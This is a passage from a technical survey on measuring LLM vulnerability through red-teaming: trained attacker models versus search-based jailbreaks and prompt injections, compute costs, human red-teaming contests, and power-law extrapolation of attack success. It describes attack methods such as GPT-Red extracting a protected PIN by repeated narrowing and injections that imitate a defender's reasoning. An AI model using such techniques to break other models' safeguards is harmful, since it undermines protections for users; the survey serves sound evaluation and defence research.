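In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to attack GPT-4o with combinations of images and text. A second model first improved the attacker's instructions by diagnosing failed attacks, and GRPO then updated the attacker's weights. On 1,680 test requests, the trained attacker succeeded 82% of the time with two iterations per request. IDEATOR, which starts a new search for every request and rewrites its image and text after each reply, succeeded 62% of the time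 with three iterations. Three iterations is a very short search, so $e_S$ was probably large. GPT-4o also judged the attacks in both training and testing, so some of the trained attacker's lead may come from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### When training becomes cheaper

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of training, $c_g$ the cost of each attack the trained model generates, and $c_s$ the cost of each search. Attacking $n$ requests costs $F + nc_g$ with training and $nc_s$ with searches. If a search costs more than a generated attack, training is cheaper once $n$ exceeds

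$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_s - c_g}$$

Cui and colleagues measure compute in equivalent language-model tokens, counting each generated image as 700,000. Training the attacker used about 6.34 billion tokens. Each attack then used 1.42 million, compared with 2.13 million for IDEATOR, so the break-even point is about 8,900 requests. It is this high because training took nearly 8,800 practice attacks, and the trained attacker saves only one iteration per request. On the 1,680 test requests, training and attacking together used about 8.7 billion tokens, while IDEATOR used 3.6 billion.

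That comparison ignores the trained attacker's higher success rate. If $p_g$ and $p_s$ are the success rates of the trained attacker and the search, the cost per success is equal at

$$n = \frac{F}{c_s\,p_g/p_s - c_g}$$

which is about 4,500 requests here. Repeated training pushes the other way. The 6.34 billion includes seven runs of the instruction-improving stage but only one of reinforcement learning. Running the reinforcement learning three times, to check that the result wasn't a fluke, would raise the original break-even point from 8,900 to about 24,600.

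When searches are long, training an attacker becomes worthwhile after far fewer requests. When Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with RL-Hammer, RL-Hammer used 3,900 queries to train one policy on 114 banking tasks. At its limit of 260 queries per combination of user task and attack goal, AutoInject would have used as many after 15 combinations.

All of these totals should include the attacker's and judge's computation as well as the defender's. For PAIR, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) adds about two arithmetic operations to the total per attacker parameter for each token the attacker processes. In *AutoRISE* (2026), where an AI agent develops attack strategies without training any weights, judging accounted for 54 to 72% of the spending.

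Leaving out the computation done in advance can make a method look much more efficient than it is. *S1-Evo* (2026) first builds a library of attack experience and then uses 687 attacker tokens per task, 43% fewer than the 1,195 used by a variant of PAIR. When the tokens used to build the library are divided among the tasks, the figure rises to 1,091, only 9% below the PAIR variant.

### Matching the method to the adversary

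Someone who wants one particular harmful answer gains nothing from being able to attack thousands of other requests. An evaluator would most naturally model this adversary with a long search on that one request, but could also train an attacker on it alone. An evaluator concerned about targeted attacks should give each search as much effort as a determined adversary would, even if that means testing fewer requests.

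A service that sells attacks, by contrast, has many customers whose requests it doesn't know in advance, and it can spread the cost of training over all of them. It may also want to avoid sending the defender hundreds of failed attempts, which the provider could notice. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that suits such a service. It writes all the user's messages for a multi-turn conversation before seeing any of the defender's replies, so it doesn't need to query the defender while preparing an attack.

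An evaluator comparing many versions of a model can save money by training one attacker and using it on them all. *AutoRISE* spent $116 developing its attacks and only $1 to $3 testing each further model. But a reused attacker measures how well its attacks transfer, which can differ greatly from how exploitable each model is. Chen and colleagues optimized attack strings on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models with one fixed attack goal. The strings succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 8% against GPT-4.1-nano, which makes GPT-4.1-nano look much more robust. Yet AutoInject succeeded on 98% of banking tasks when it optimized its attacks against GPT-4.1-nano directly. The direct test covered more attack goals, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 90 points.

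A reused attacker can still catch obvious regressions between versions, but to compare exploitability, the evaluator should optimize against each version with the same budget. Starting every run from the same general-purpose attacker can reduce the optimization needed, provided none of the versions were trained on its attacks.

### New requests for the policy, new replies for the search

A policy can do well on its training requests by memorizing what worked on each one. Chen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer's policy on eight combinations of user task and attack goal from four kinds of work. Against GPT-5-nano, the model it had trained on, its success rate was 25%, compared with 10% for AutoInject's transferred strings. But all of RL-Hammer's successes came from the two banking combinations, which were in its training distribution.

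Evaluators should therefore measure a trained attacker on requests it has never seen, and the choice of those requests affects the result. Feng and colleagues trained on a random 80% of AdvBench and found that success on the remaining 20% closely tracked success on the training requests. With the same judge and the same three defenders, average success was 80% on the whole of AdvBench but 49% on HarmBench, a separate dataset. HarmBench's requests may simply be harder to attack, but the results on the held-out 20% did not indicate that the attacker would do so much worse on another dataset.

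Near-duplicates are another problem. Cui and colleagues removed training requests that closely overlapped with a test request, but such a filter could miss paraphrases. They had also generated extra training requests by following the test benchmark's procedure, so their result is weak evidence about requests from other sources.

A search overfits differently, because the defender's replies are random and a search that stops at its first success may return an attack that worked only by luck. If a search tries 100 prompts that each succeed 2% of the time, it has an 87% chance of at least one success, but the prompt that succeeded will still work only 2% of the time when sent again. AutoInject stops at the first attempt that achieves the attack goal and leaves the user's task intact.

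The right figure depends on the threat model. An attacker who can keep trying in a chat window has an 87% chance of success, while one who can plant only a single email has a 2% chance. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, random alterations of the prompt succeeded on 5% of HarmBench requests with one attempt and 68% with fifty. The trained attacker succeeded on 71% with one attempt and nearly 100% with fifty.

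Efficient searches can find a successful prompt but tend not to show how reliably it works, because they sample few replies to each prompt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models the attack that tries many random variants of a prompt. It finds that the attacker should never use a variant twice if another reply to the same variant takes as many resources as a new variant. Even when each new variant takes extra resources equal to one reply, because the defender has to read it first, the best number of replies per variant in its fitted model is only about four.

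To measure how reliably the attacks found by search work, the evaluator can resend each winning attack, perhaps 20 times, and average the success rates over all requests, counting failed searches as zero. The search did not use these new replies to choose its attacks, so they serve as test data, as new requests do for a trained attacker. Repeating the whole search on each request shows how much its success depends on chance. Measuring the effect of chance on a trained attacker also takes several attempts per request and more than one training run.

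### Between training and searching

AutoInject updates the attacker's weights as it searches, so it can learn from its failures on each combination, though it can't carry lessons from one to the next. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own version of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, which leaves the weights fixed. The two methods did about equally well against two small open models. AutoInject succeeded on 42.5% of tasks against one and 35% against the other, and the search succeeded on 40% and 35%. Against GPT-5-nano, with the same attacker model, critic and query budget, AutoInject succeeded on 36.6% and the search on 13.9%. Updating the weights appears to help most against defenders that are hard to break.

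Other methods train a generator on the results of searches. AmpleGCG (2024) trained a language model on suffixes found by GCG, so that the model could write new ones without another search. AdvPrompter, from the same year, alternated between searching for readable suffixes and training a model to produce them. Such generators can be much less effective against defenders other than the one they were trained against. When Feng and colleagues tested a later generator, ADV-LLM, on HarmBench, it succeeded on 70% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B but only 28% against GPT-4.1-mini. They attribute the higher figure to ADV-LLM's training with full access to the closely related Llama 3 8B.

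A search can also reuse what it learned on earlier requests, without any training, by keeping notes. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a search that builds a memory of attack skills over 400 requests. On three defenders, its successful attacks took 20 to 52% less effort on average than those of the strongest alternative for each defender, not counting a fixed 1,145 search steps for start-up. Because the memory grows, the result on each request depends on the requests before it. An evaluator should either freeze the memory before the final test or repeat the test with the requests in a different order.

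Training and note-keeping can be combined. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 ten new tasks that required making a coding agent leak data. Both could move between tasks and carry lessons from one to another. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones.

### A trained attacker inside a search

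A trained attacker can also write the prompts in PAIR, TAP and similar searches. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether this helps. The method trains an attacker and a defender together and rewards the attacker for using neglected combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. Yu and colleagues put this attacker, the MAGIC attacker and an untrained base model into four search procedures, keeping the query budget, judge and settings the same. They ran the searches against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, neither of which was used in training. The figures are success rates in percent on 320 HarmBench requests.

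| Defender | Attacker | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Base | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | MAGIC | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | DACE | 1.9 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Base | 1.9 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | MAGIC | 2.2 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | DACE | 3.8 | 15.0 | 12.8 | 11.9 | 20.9 |

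The DACE attacker beat the base model in all eight combinations of search and defender, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Five of the eight differences are individually statistically significant, but neither of the PAIR differences is. The comparison is also based on a single run. The MAGIC attacker beat the base model in seven of the eight combinations, so much of the benefit may come from training in general rather than from DACE's particular rewards.

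With a single attempt and no search, the DACE attacker led by only about 1.9 points. Yu and colleagues argue that the lead grows inside a search because the attacker gives the search a broader range of starting points. But repeated attempts alone could also widen the lead. If a single attempt succeeds 1.9% of the time for one attacker and 3.8% for another, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds about 9% and 17% of the time, which turns a 2-point lead into an 8-point lead. The experiment does show that searching didn't erase the benefit of training.

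The absolute success rates are probably too low. A filter in front of GPT-5.5 blocked blatantly harmful prompts, and Yu and colleagues counted the blocked prompts as failed attacks. AutoDAN relies on the defender to rewrite prompts, which both defenders usually refused to do. None of the attackers had trained against either defender, so a new attacker trained against one of them might do considerably better.

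For an evaluator with enough resources, the strongest of these options is to train an attacker against the frozen defender and then use it inside a search on each new request. If the search raises success from 40% to 55%, and the gain persists when the evaluator resends the winning attacks, the trained attacker alone missed at least 15 points of the defender's vulnerability. Some of those points may come from imperfect training rather than the amortization gap. If the search adds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the trained attacker missed little, because the search may miss the same attacks.

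## Using people as attackers

People can also attack a frozen defender, which is known as human red-teaming. Any verified success counts toward the same lower bound on worst-case vulnerability. People sometimes find weaknesses with attacks that no algorithm has tried, but their success rate is hard to interpret because it depends on who takes part, what earns a prize and what participants learn as they go.

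### What people bring

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists three tactics that people discovered and that automated methods don't naturally find: spreading a request over several turns, phrasing it in the past tense and splitting it into pieces. Once discovered, each worked on many models. The paper also notes that people often miss the unnatural strings that gradient searches find, so neither kind of attacker can replace the other.

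People can also use context. Someone attacking an email assistant can work out what the user is waiting for and disguise the injection to match. A person who knows how a defence works can look for the assumption it depends on. Nasr and colleagues think the designers of a defence are often in the best position to find its weaknesses, and they urge companies to give human attackers full details of any defences in the system.

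### A contest with more than 500 participants

As part of their study of twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a task from AgentDojo with a harmful action that participants had to trick the agent into taking. Participants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and saw whether the attack had worked. They could then revise the injection and try again.

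At least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The automated search described earlier was run on 29 of the same scenarios, with up to 800 queries each, and succeeded in 69% of them.

The 100% counts a scenario as broken if any of many attackers succeeded. If 150 people attack a scenario and each independently has a 2% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.98^{150}$, or 95%. The search had only one run per scenario. More runs might have raised its success rate, depending on why it failed. If every scenario had the same 69% chance of being broken, a second run would raise the total to $1-0.31^2$, or 90%. If the failures were all in scenarios that the search can never break, the total would stay at 69%.

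Individual participants' results were much closer to the search's. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The crowd's combined result is the right one to use as a lower bound on vulnerability, because one person's success is enough to show that the defender can be broken. But unless the successful attacks work again when resent, that result applies to an adversary who can make as many attempts as the whole crowd did.

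The contest also did not test people's ability to plan an attack around how a defence works, which is one of their main advantages. Participants could not do this because the organisers hid the models' names and did not tell them that a defence might be in place.

### Why people make a poor measuring instrument

A second contest, in late 2025, shows how much the results can depend on a few people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Five families of near-identical attacks worked across several models and scenarios, and four of them each came from a single person. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If its inventor hadn't entered, some of the models might have looked considerably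 safer.

Because participants' skill varied so much, the average success rate is a poor measure of what the strongest attackers can do. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, but participants collectively broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers usually lack. The rates are therefore a plausible upper bound on how often real attacks succeed, but not on worst-case vulnerability, since a better attacker could succeed far more often than the average contestant.

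Incentives also affect the results. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. The organisers wanted to encourage new ideas, but these rules also gave people a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked, which does not increase the number of scenarios broken.

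People also learn during the exercise. Nasr and colleagues also ran a version of each defended challenge without the defence. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded. For each defence, it uses the model with the highest attack success rate when undefended.

| Defence | Model | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
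| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Grok 4 | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |

The model appeared easier to attack with three of the defences than without them. PromptGuard and Protect AI only filter out suspicious text, so they are very unlikely to have helped any given attack. A more likely explanation is that the submissions differed. Some participants may have perfected an attack on the undefended version and then reused it on a defended one, or more skilled people may have chosen the defended versions. An automated attacker doesn't have this problem, because an evaluator can start it from the same weights for each test.

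Human effort is hard to measure. Participants can report how many hours they spent, but nobody can check their answers. Server logs are more objective but incomplete. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) timed users from their first submission to their first success, which includes any breaks and leaves out any thinking before the first submission.

Nobody can repeat a contest exactly. The participants will have learned from the first one, and the developers may have trained on its attacks. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, shared the attacks from their contest with the companies whose models they tested. An attack that worked once may also fail when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues sent a sample of winning attacks again to the models they had broken, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

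### GPT-Red against the human attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a comparison that seems to reverse the result from Nasr and colleagues' contest. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed and had GPT-Red write new attacks against GPT-5.1 to replace the human-written ones. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5, which had one attempt and could not query the defender, roughly matched the people.

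The 13% is probably an average over some selection of human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate. It is almost certainly not the crowd's combined result, because participants in the original contest collectively broke every model in at least 35% of the scenarios it faced. It is also higher than any model's success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5%. If the 13% is such an average, the two comparisons don't conflict, because Nasr and colleagues compared one run of a search with the best of a crowd, while OpenAI compared a highly trained attacker with something closer to a typical contestant.

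The two sides also had different resources. GPT-Red had gone through a very large training run, which included practice against other OpenAI models, and it often sees the defender's token probabilities. The contestants shared $40,000 in prizes, didn't know which model they were attacking, and saw only its output and the judges' scores. They also attacked GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off, so the success rates would shift if OpenAI's internal copy of the contest used a different reasoning setting.

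GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well on its first attempt as people who could experiment with their attacks. An evaluator with access to such a model has little reason to hire people of average skill to write routine attacks.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. They couldn't test this fully, because their comparison fixed the scenario, the attacker's goal and where the injection would go. GPT-Red can also find new classes of attack. An early version found one in which the planted text imitates the defender's own reasoning, which Wallace and colleagues describe as new at the time. The contestants used this tactic too, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

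Wallace and colleagues also replayed the human attacks from the contest against GPT-5.6, and none of them worked. This shows that GPT-5.6 resists attacks people wrote for older models, but not how well people would do if they could experiment on GPT-5.6 itself.

### People who automate their attacks

Many skilled attackers write programs to help them. Mulla and colleagues studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people try to break protected language models, from February 2024 to March 2025. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Fully automated attacks succeeded 76.9% of the time, and partly automated ones 63.1%.

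This doesn't mean that adding a person makes an automated attack worse, because users chose their own methods, and some may have mixed the two after their first approach failed on a hard challenge. Persistence also explains part of the gap between automated and manual work. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a user who gave up after three tries would usually count as a manual failure. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, users who succeeded manually could finish about five times faster than those who automated. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out.

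### A forecast that human attackers will fall behind

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as defending models improve. They ran four automated attacks with more than 600 pairs of attacking and defending models, and fitted curves that predict success from the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. To extend this to people, they assumed a human attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%. By their median curve, this attacker would succeed on about 31% of requests against a defender with the same score, and on about 11% against one that scores 95%.

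The prediction depends heavily on the assumed score. Lowering it to 80% would cut the attacker's success against the first defender from 31% to about 10%. More fundamentally, an exam score is a doubtful measure of how well someone attacks language models. The contests provide no evidence that the few people who found the most widely effective attacks were the best at exams. Even among the models Panfilov and colleagues tested, success at attacking correlated more closely with scores on social-science questions than with scores on scientific and technical ones, perhaps because persuasion matters.

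Attacking skill can also improve without any change in general ability, as it did when reinforcement learning made the attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* far more successful. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make their prediction wrong. They also acknowledge that people reuse a newly discovered exploit on other harmful requests, which their four attacks don't do. People can use stronger models as tools too, so their ability isn't really fixed.

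The contest data offer only weak support for the forecast. Across the 13 models that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, human attackers succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on a science benchmark, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and the contest tested prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. More capable models did tend to be more robust within the Claude family, but the developer's training seems to matter more than general ability.

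The forecast's general direction is plausible, at least for people working alone and without tools. Its specific percentages aren't a reason to stop using human attackers. A low human success rate in future could mean that defenders have become robust or that people have become a weaker test of them.

### Training an attacker on what people find

People are better at discovering a new kind of attack than at measuring how often it works, so an evaluator can leave the measuring to an automated attacker:

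1. Give a few experts a description of the defence and access to the frozen defender, and pay them for attacks that differ from those already known.
2. Resend each winning attack many times, and have people check the replies.
3. Use the confirmed examples to teach an attacker model the tactic, then train it by reinforcement learning against the same frozen defender.
4. Measure the trained attacker's success on requests that neither the experts nor the attacker has worked on.

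The examples help because reinforcement learning needs some early successes to learn from. If imitating an expert's tactic raises an attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 5%, the share of eight-attack groups with at least one success rises from under 1% to about 34%.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gives a small example of a trained attacker using a written idea. The attacker's starting material suggested several ways to disguise an attack, including writing it in another language. The trained model sometimes wrote attacks in other languages, although its developers hadn't explicitly trained it to. Retraining may not always be necessary for an attacker to use a new idea, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red readily follows a few examples or a general description of a strategy.

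When experts' time is limited, they should work on the most robust defender available. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

An attacker that starts from a human discovery may keep refining that one tactic, so an evaluator should also train an attacker that starts without it. People can also learn from trained attackers. A Go expert learned the ring attack from a trained attacker's games, and experts who read a trained attacker's successful attacks may likewise recognise a general weakness that the attacker has exploited in only one form.

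## Setting the budget and reading success against effort

An attacker's success rate depends on how much effort goes into the attack. When Feng and colleagues tried random alterations on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on about 5% of requests with one attempt and almost 98% with 1,000. Someone who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge how vulnerable the model is.

### Four kinds of effort

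Attempts per request are only one kind of effort. An attacker can also do better because it had more training, sent the defender more queries while preparing its attack, or started from a more capable model. Some queries only help the attacker improve a draft and don't count toward the final result. PISmith's attacker, for instance, sends 15,000 queries during training, none of which are counted as attempts in its single-attempt success rate.

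| Kind of effort | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations or GPU-days, including failed runs and any earlier attacker that training started from |
| Attempts per request | Success at several numbers of attempts, and whether the attacker could learn between them |
| Queries to the defender | Totals for training and for each test request, and what the attacker saw after each query |
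| General ability | The attacker model and version, a benchmark score, and any removal of refusals or training in attacking |

Arithmetic operations are the best common unit for most of this effort. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that running time can vary by orders of magnitude with hardware and software, while the number of operations stays the same. The attacker and the judge can account for most of the total. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter defender processes 1,000 tokens per query, a 32-billion-parameter attacker processes 500, and a 13-billion-parameter judge processes 1,500. At two operations per parameter per token, they use 14, 32 and 39 trillion operations per query, respectively. Counting only the defender's share would make the attack look about six times as efficient as it is.

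Outsiders can't do this calculation for a closed model, because they don't know its size. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for running many attacks on the same model, records tokens and calls instead. Against GPT-5.2, the lightest methods used fewer than 200,000 tokens in total, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo, X-Teaming and several others used roughly 1.6 to 3.3 million, at least eight times as many. A ranking by success rate alone would not show this difference. The number of calls is worth reporting even when the operations are known, because providers limit how quickly a user can send queries.

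### From one attempt to many

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single attempt succeeds on request $i$. For independent attempts, averaging the earlier formula for at least one success over $K$ requests gives

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N$$

The single-attempt success rate, which is the average of the $p_i$, doesn't determine this number. Suppose two defenders have a single-attempt rate of 10%. If every request has a 10% chance of breaking the first defender on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed on 65% of requests, and at least one of fifty on more than 99%. If a tenth of the requests always break the second defender and the others never do, its rate stays at 10% however many attempts the attacker makes. An evaluator therefore needs to record successes separately for each request, because the overall average is the same for both defenders.

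### Why the average follows a power law

On any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. With a success probability of $p = 0.01$ per attempt, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. But success rates averaged over a benchmark often rise much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced this slower rise to a small share of requests on which any single attempt is extremely unlikely to succeed.

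When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-pN}$. After $N$ attempts, a request with $p$ far above $1/N$ has almost certainly broken, and one with $p$ far below $1/N$ almost certainly hasn't. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$. If the density of requests near $p = 0$ is $Cp^{\alpha-1}$, the unbroken share for large $N$ is

$$\int_0^\infty C p^{\alpha-1} e^{-pN}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,N^{-\alpha}$$

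where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. (The upper limit of the integral can be infinite because large values of $p$ contribute almost nothing.) This is a power law. With $\alpha = 0.4$, making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share to $10^{-0.4}$, or 40%, of what it was. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

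They checked the explanation on data from repeated attacks on several companies' models, using 159 HarmBench requests. Most of the models had the predicted tail of very hard requests. Llama 3 8B didn't, because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, and the attack success rate against it rose faster than any power law.

### Predicting success at larger budgets

If the power law holds, an evaluator can estimate $\alpha$ from a modest number of attempts and predict the result of many more. SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues published in 2026, does this by assuming that the $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. For large $N$ it gives

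$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The evaluator makes $n$ attempts on every request, counts the successes on each, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The version that usually worked best needs only $\alpha$. It applies the law at both $n$ and $N$ and divides one result by the other, which cancels the constant in front:

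$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 100 attempts per request succeed on 40% of requests, and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, the share of requests still unbroken falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.398, or 0.24, so the predicted success rate is about 76%. At 10,000 attempts, the predicted rate is about 90%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, defender and judge, making 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests to establish the true values. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability. The simpler method therefore assigns a probability of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. But a request with $p = 0.005$ has a 61% chance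 of no successes in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

Attacks can also change rank as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM's generated suffixes had a higher single-attempt success rate than random text alterations. By 15 attempts the alterations were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted values of $\alpha$ were 0.37 for the alterations and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. Under the paper's formula, a smaller $\alpha$ means slower growth, although one passage in the paper states the opposite. An evaluator who chose between these attacks after one attempt each would have picked the weaker one for any adversary able to make dozens of attempts.

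Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate $\tau$:

$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This estimate is very sensitive to $\alpha$. In the example above, reaching 95% would take about 50,000 attempts with $\alpha = 0.4$, but almost 400,000 with $\alpha = 0.3$. The three published tests were much easier, since each used 200 attempts per request to predict a number between 223 and 484. The predictions were within 20% of the true values.

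Testing more requests usually improves the estimate of $\alpha$ more than making more attempts on each. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimates from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. With a fixed benchmark of 159 requests, the evaluator should test all of them and use the rest of the budget for extra attempts.

### What the extrapolation leaves out

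The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. It implies that every request will eventually break, although a filter might block some of them every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests never breaks and success levels off at $1-\pi$. But after 100 failures, an evaluator can't tell a request with $p = 0$ from one with $p = 0.0001$. SABER still underestimates more often than it overestimates, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim.

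*Escaping Alignment* disputes the power law. The study tried 10,000 random variations on each of 400 requests against two Qwen2.5 models, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The local exponent, which would be constant under a true power law, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The paper proposes a distribution with fewer extremely hard requests than the Beta. When fitted to 100 variations per request and tested on up to 10,000, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2 on average. SABER's Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 on one defender and almost 2 on the other. If the exponent keeps rising, a power law fitted to a small number of attempts will make the defender look safer than it is.

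The judge's false positives add up over many attempts and are a real problem for the Qwen results. In a blind audit, human auditors agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags on the smaller model. The new distribution still predicted better than the Beta model under a stricter judge, so the finding about the curve's shape is more trustworthy than the success rates. Evaluators should have people check the first success on each request before fitting any curve.

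The main limitation of these methods is that they extrapolate one attacker's success rate and don't predict how a better attacker would do. At 1,000 attempts against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a 75% success rate, while Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to write attacks, succeeded on nearly 100% of the same requests. Even a perfect prediction for ADV-LLM would therefore have underestimated the defender's vulnerability at that budget by about 25 points. Extrapolating to more attempts doesn't help, because the basic Beta model predicts 100% success for every attacker if $N$ is large enough.

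### Learning between attempts

The formulas above also assume that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next. In the test by Wallace and colleagues mentioned earlier, the attacker had to write a single message that made a GPT-5-series defender violate a higher-priority instruction from the developer. The attacker did better when it revised its message after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

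One of GPT-Red's attacks shows how much feedback can help. The defender was protecting a four-digit PIN, and GPT-Red found it by repeatedly narrowing the range of possibilities. Fourteen questions that each halve the remaining possibilities are enough to identify any four-digit number, whereas 14 independent random guesses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, would almost always fail.

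Extrapolating from independent attempts can therefore greatly underestimate the success of an adversary who can learn from earlier attempts. Comparing attackers by number of queries slightly favors the sequential attacker, which may use more compute per query because it has to process a growing record of earlier attempts. Sequential attacks can also get stuck, as most of Nasr and colleagues' searches did, so an evaluator who divides the query budget among several runs should report the number and length of the runs.

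### The attacker's general ability

Two attacker models given the same number of queries may get very different results because one is more capable. Panfilov and colleagues estimated how large this effect can be by fitting curves to results from more than 600 pairs of models. They removed the attackers' refusals, ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the highest success rate for each pair.

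If $a$ is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and $t$ the defender's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For most defenders, success follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as the gap changes. The median curve is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta - 0.79)}}$$

When the attacker and defender have equal scores, the predicted success rate is the 31% mentioned earlier. It falls to 9% if the attacker scores 62% and the defender 80%, and rises to 68% if those scores are swapped. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 defenders also predicted results fairly well for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which were not included in the fit.

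Four of the 29 defenders, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were much more robust than their scores predicted, even against far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's tendency to refuse too much and adversarial training in Llama 3 8B may explain this. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Because of such exceptions, an evaluator can't judge how robust a particular defender is from the gap alone. The curve also depends on the attack, since TAP kept working against stronger defenders than the other methods did.

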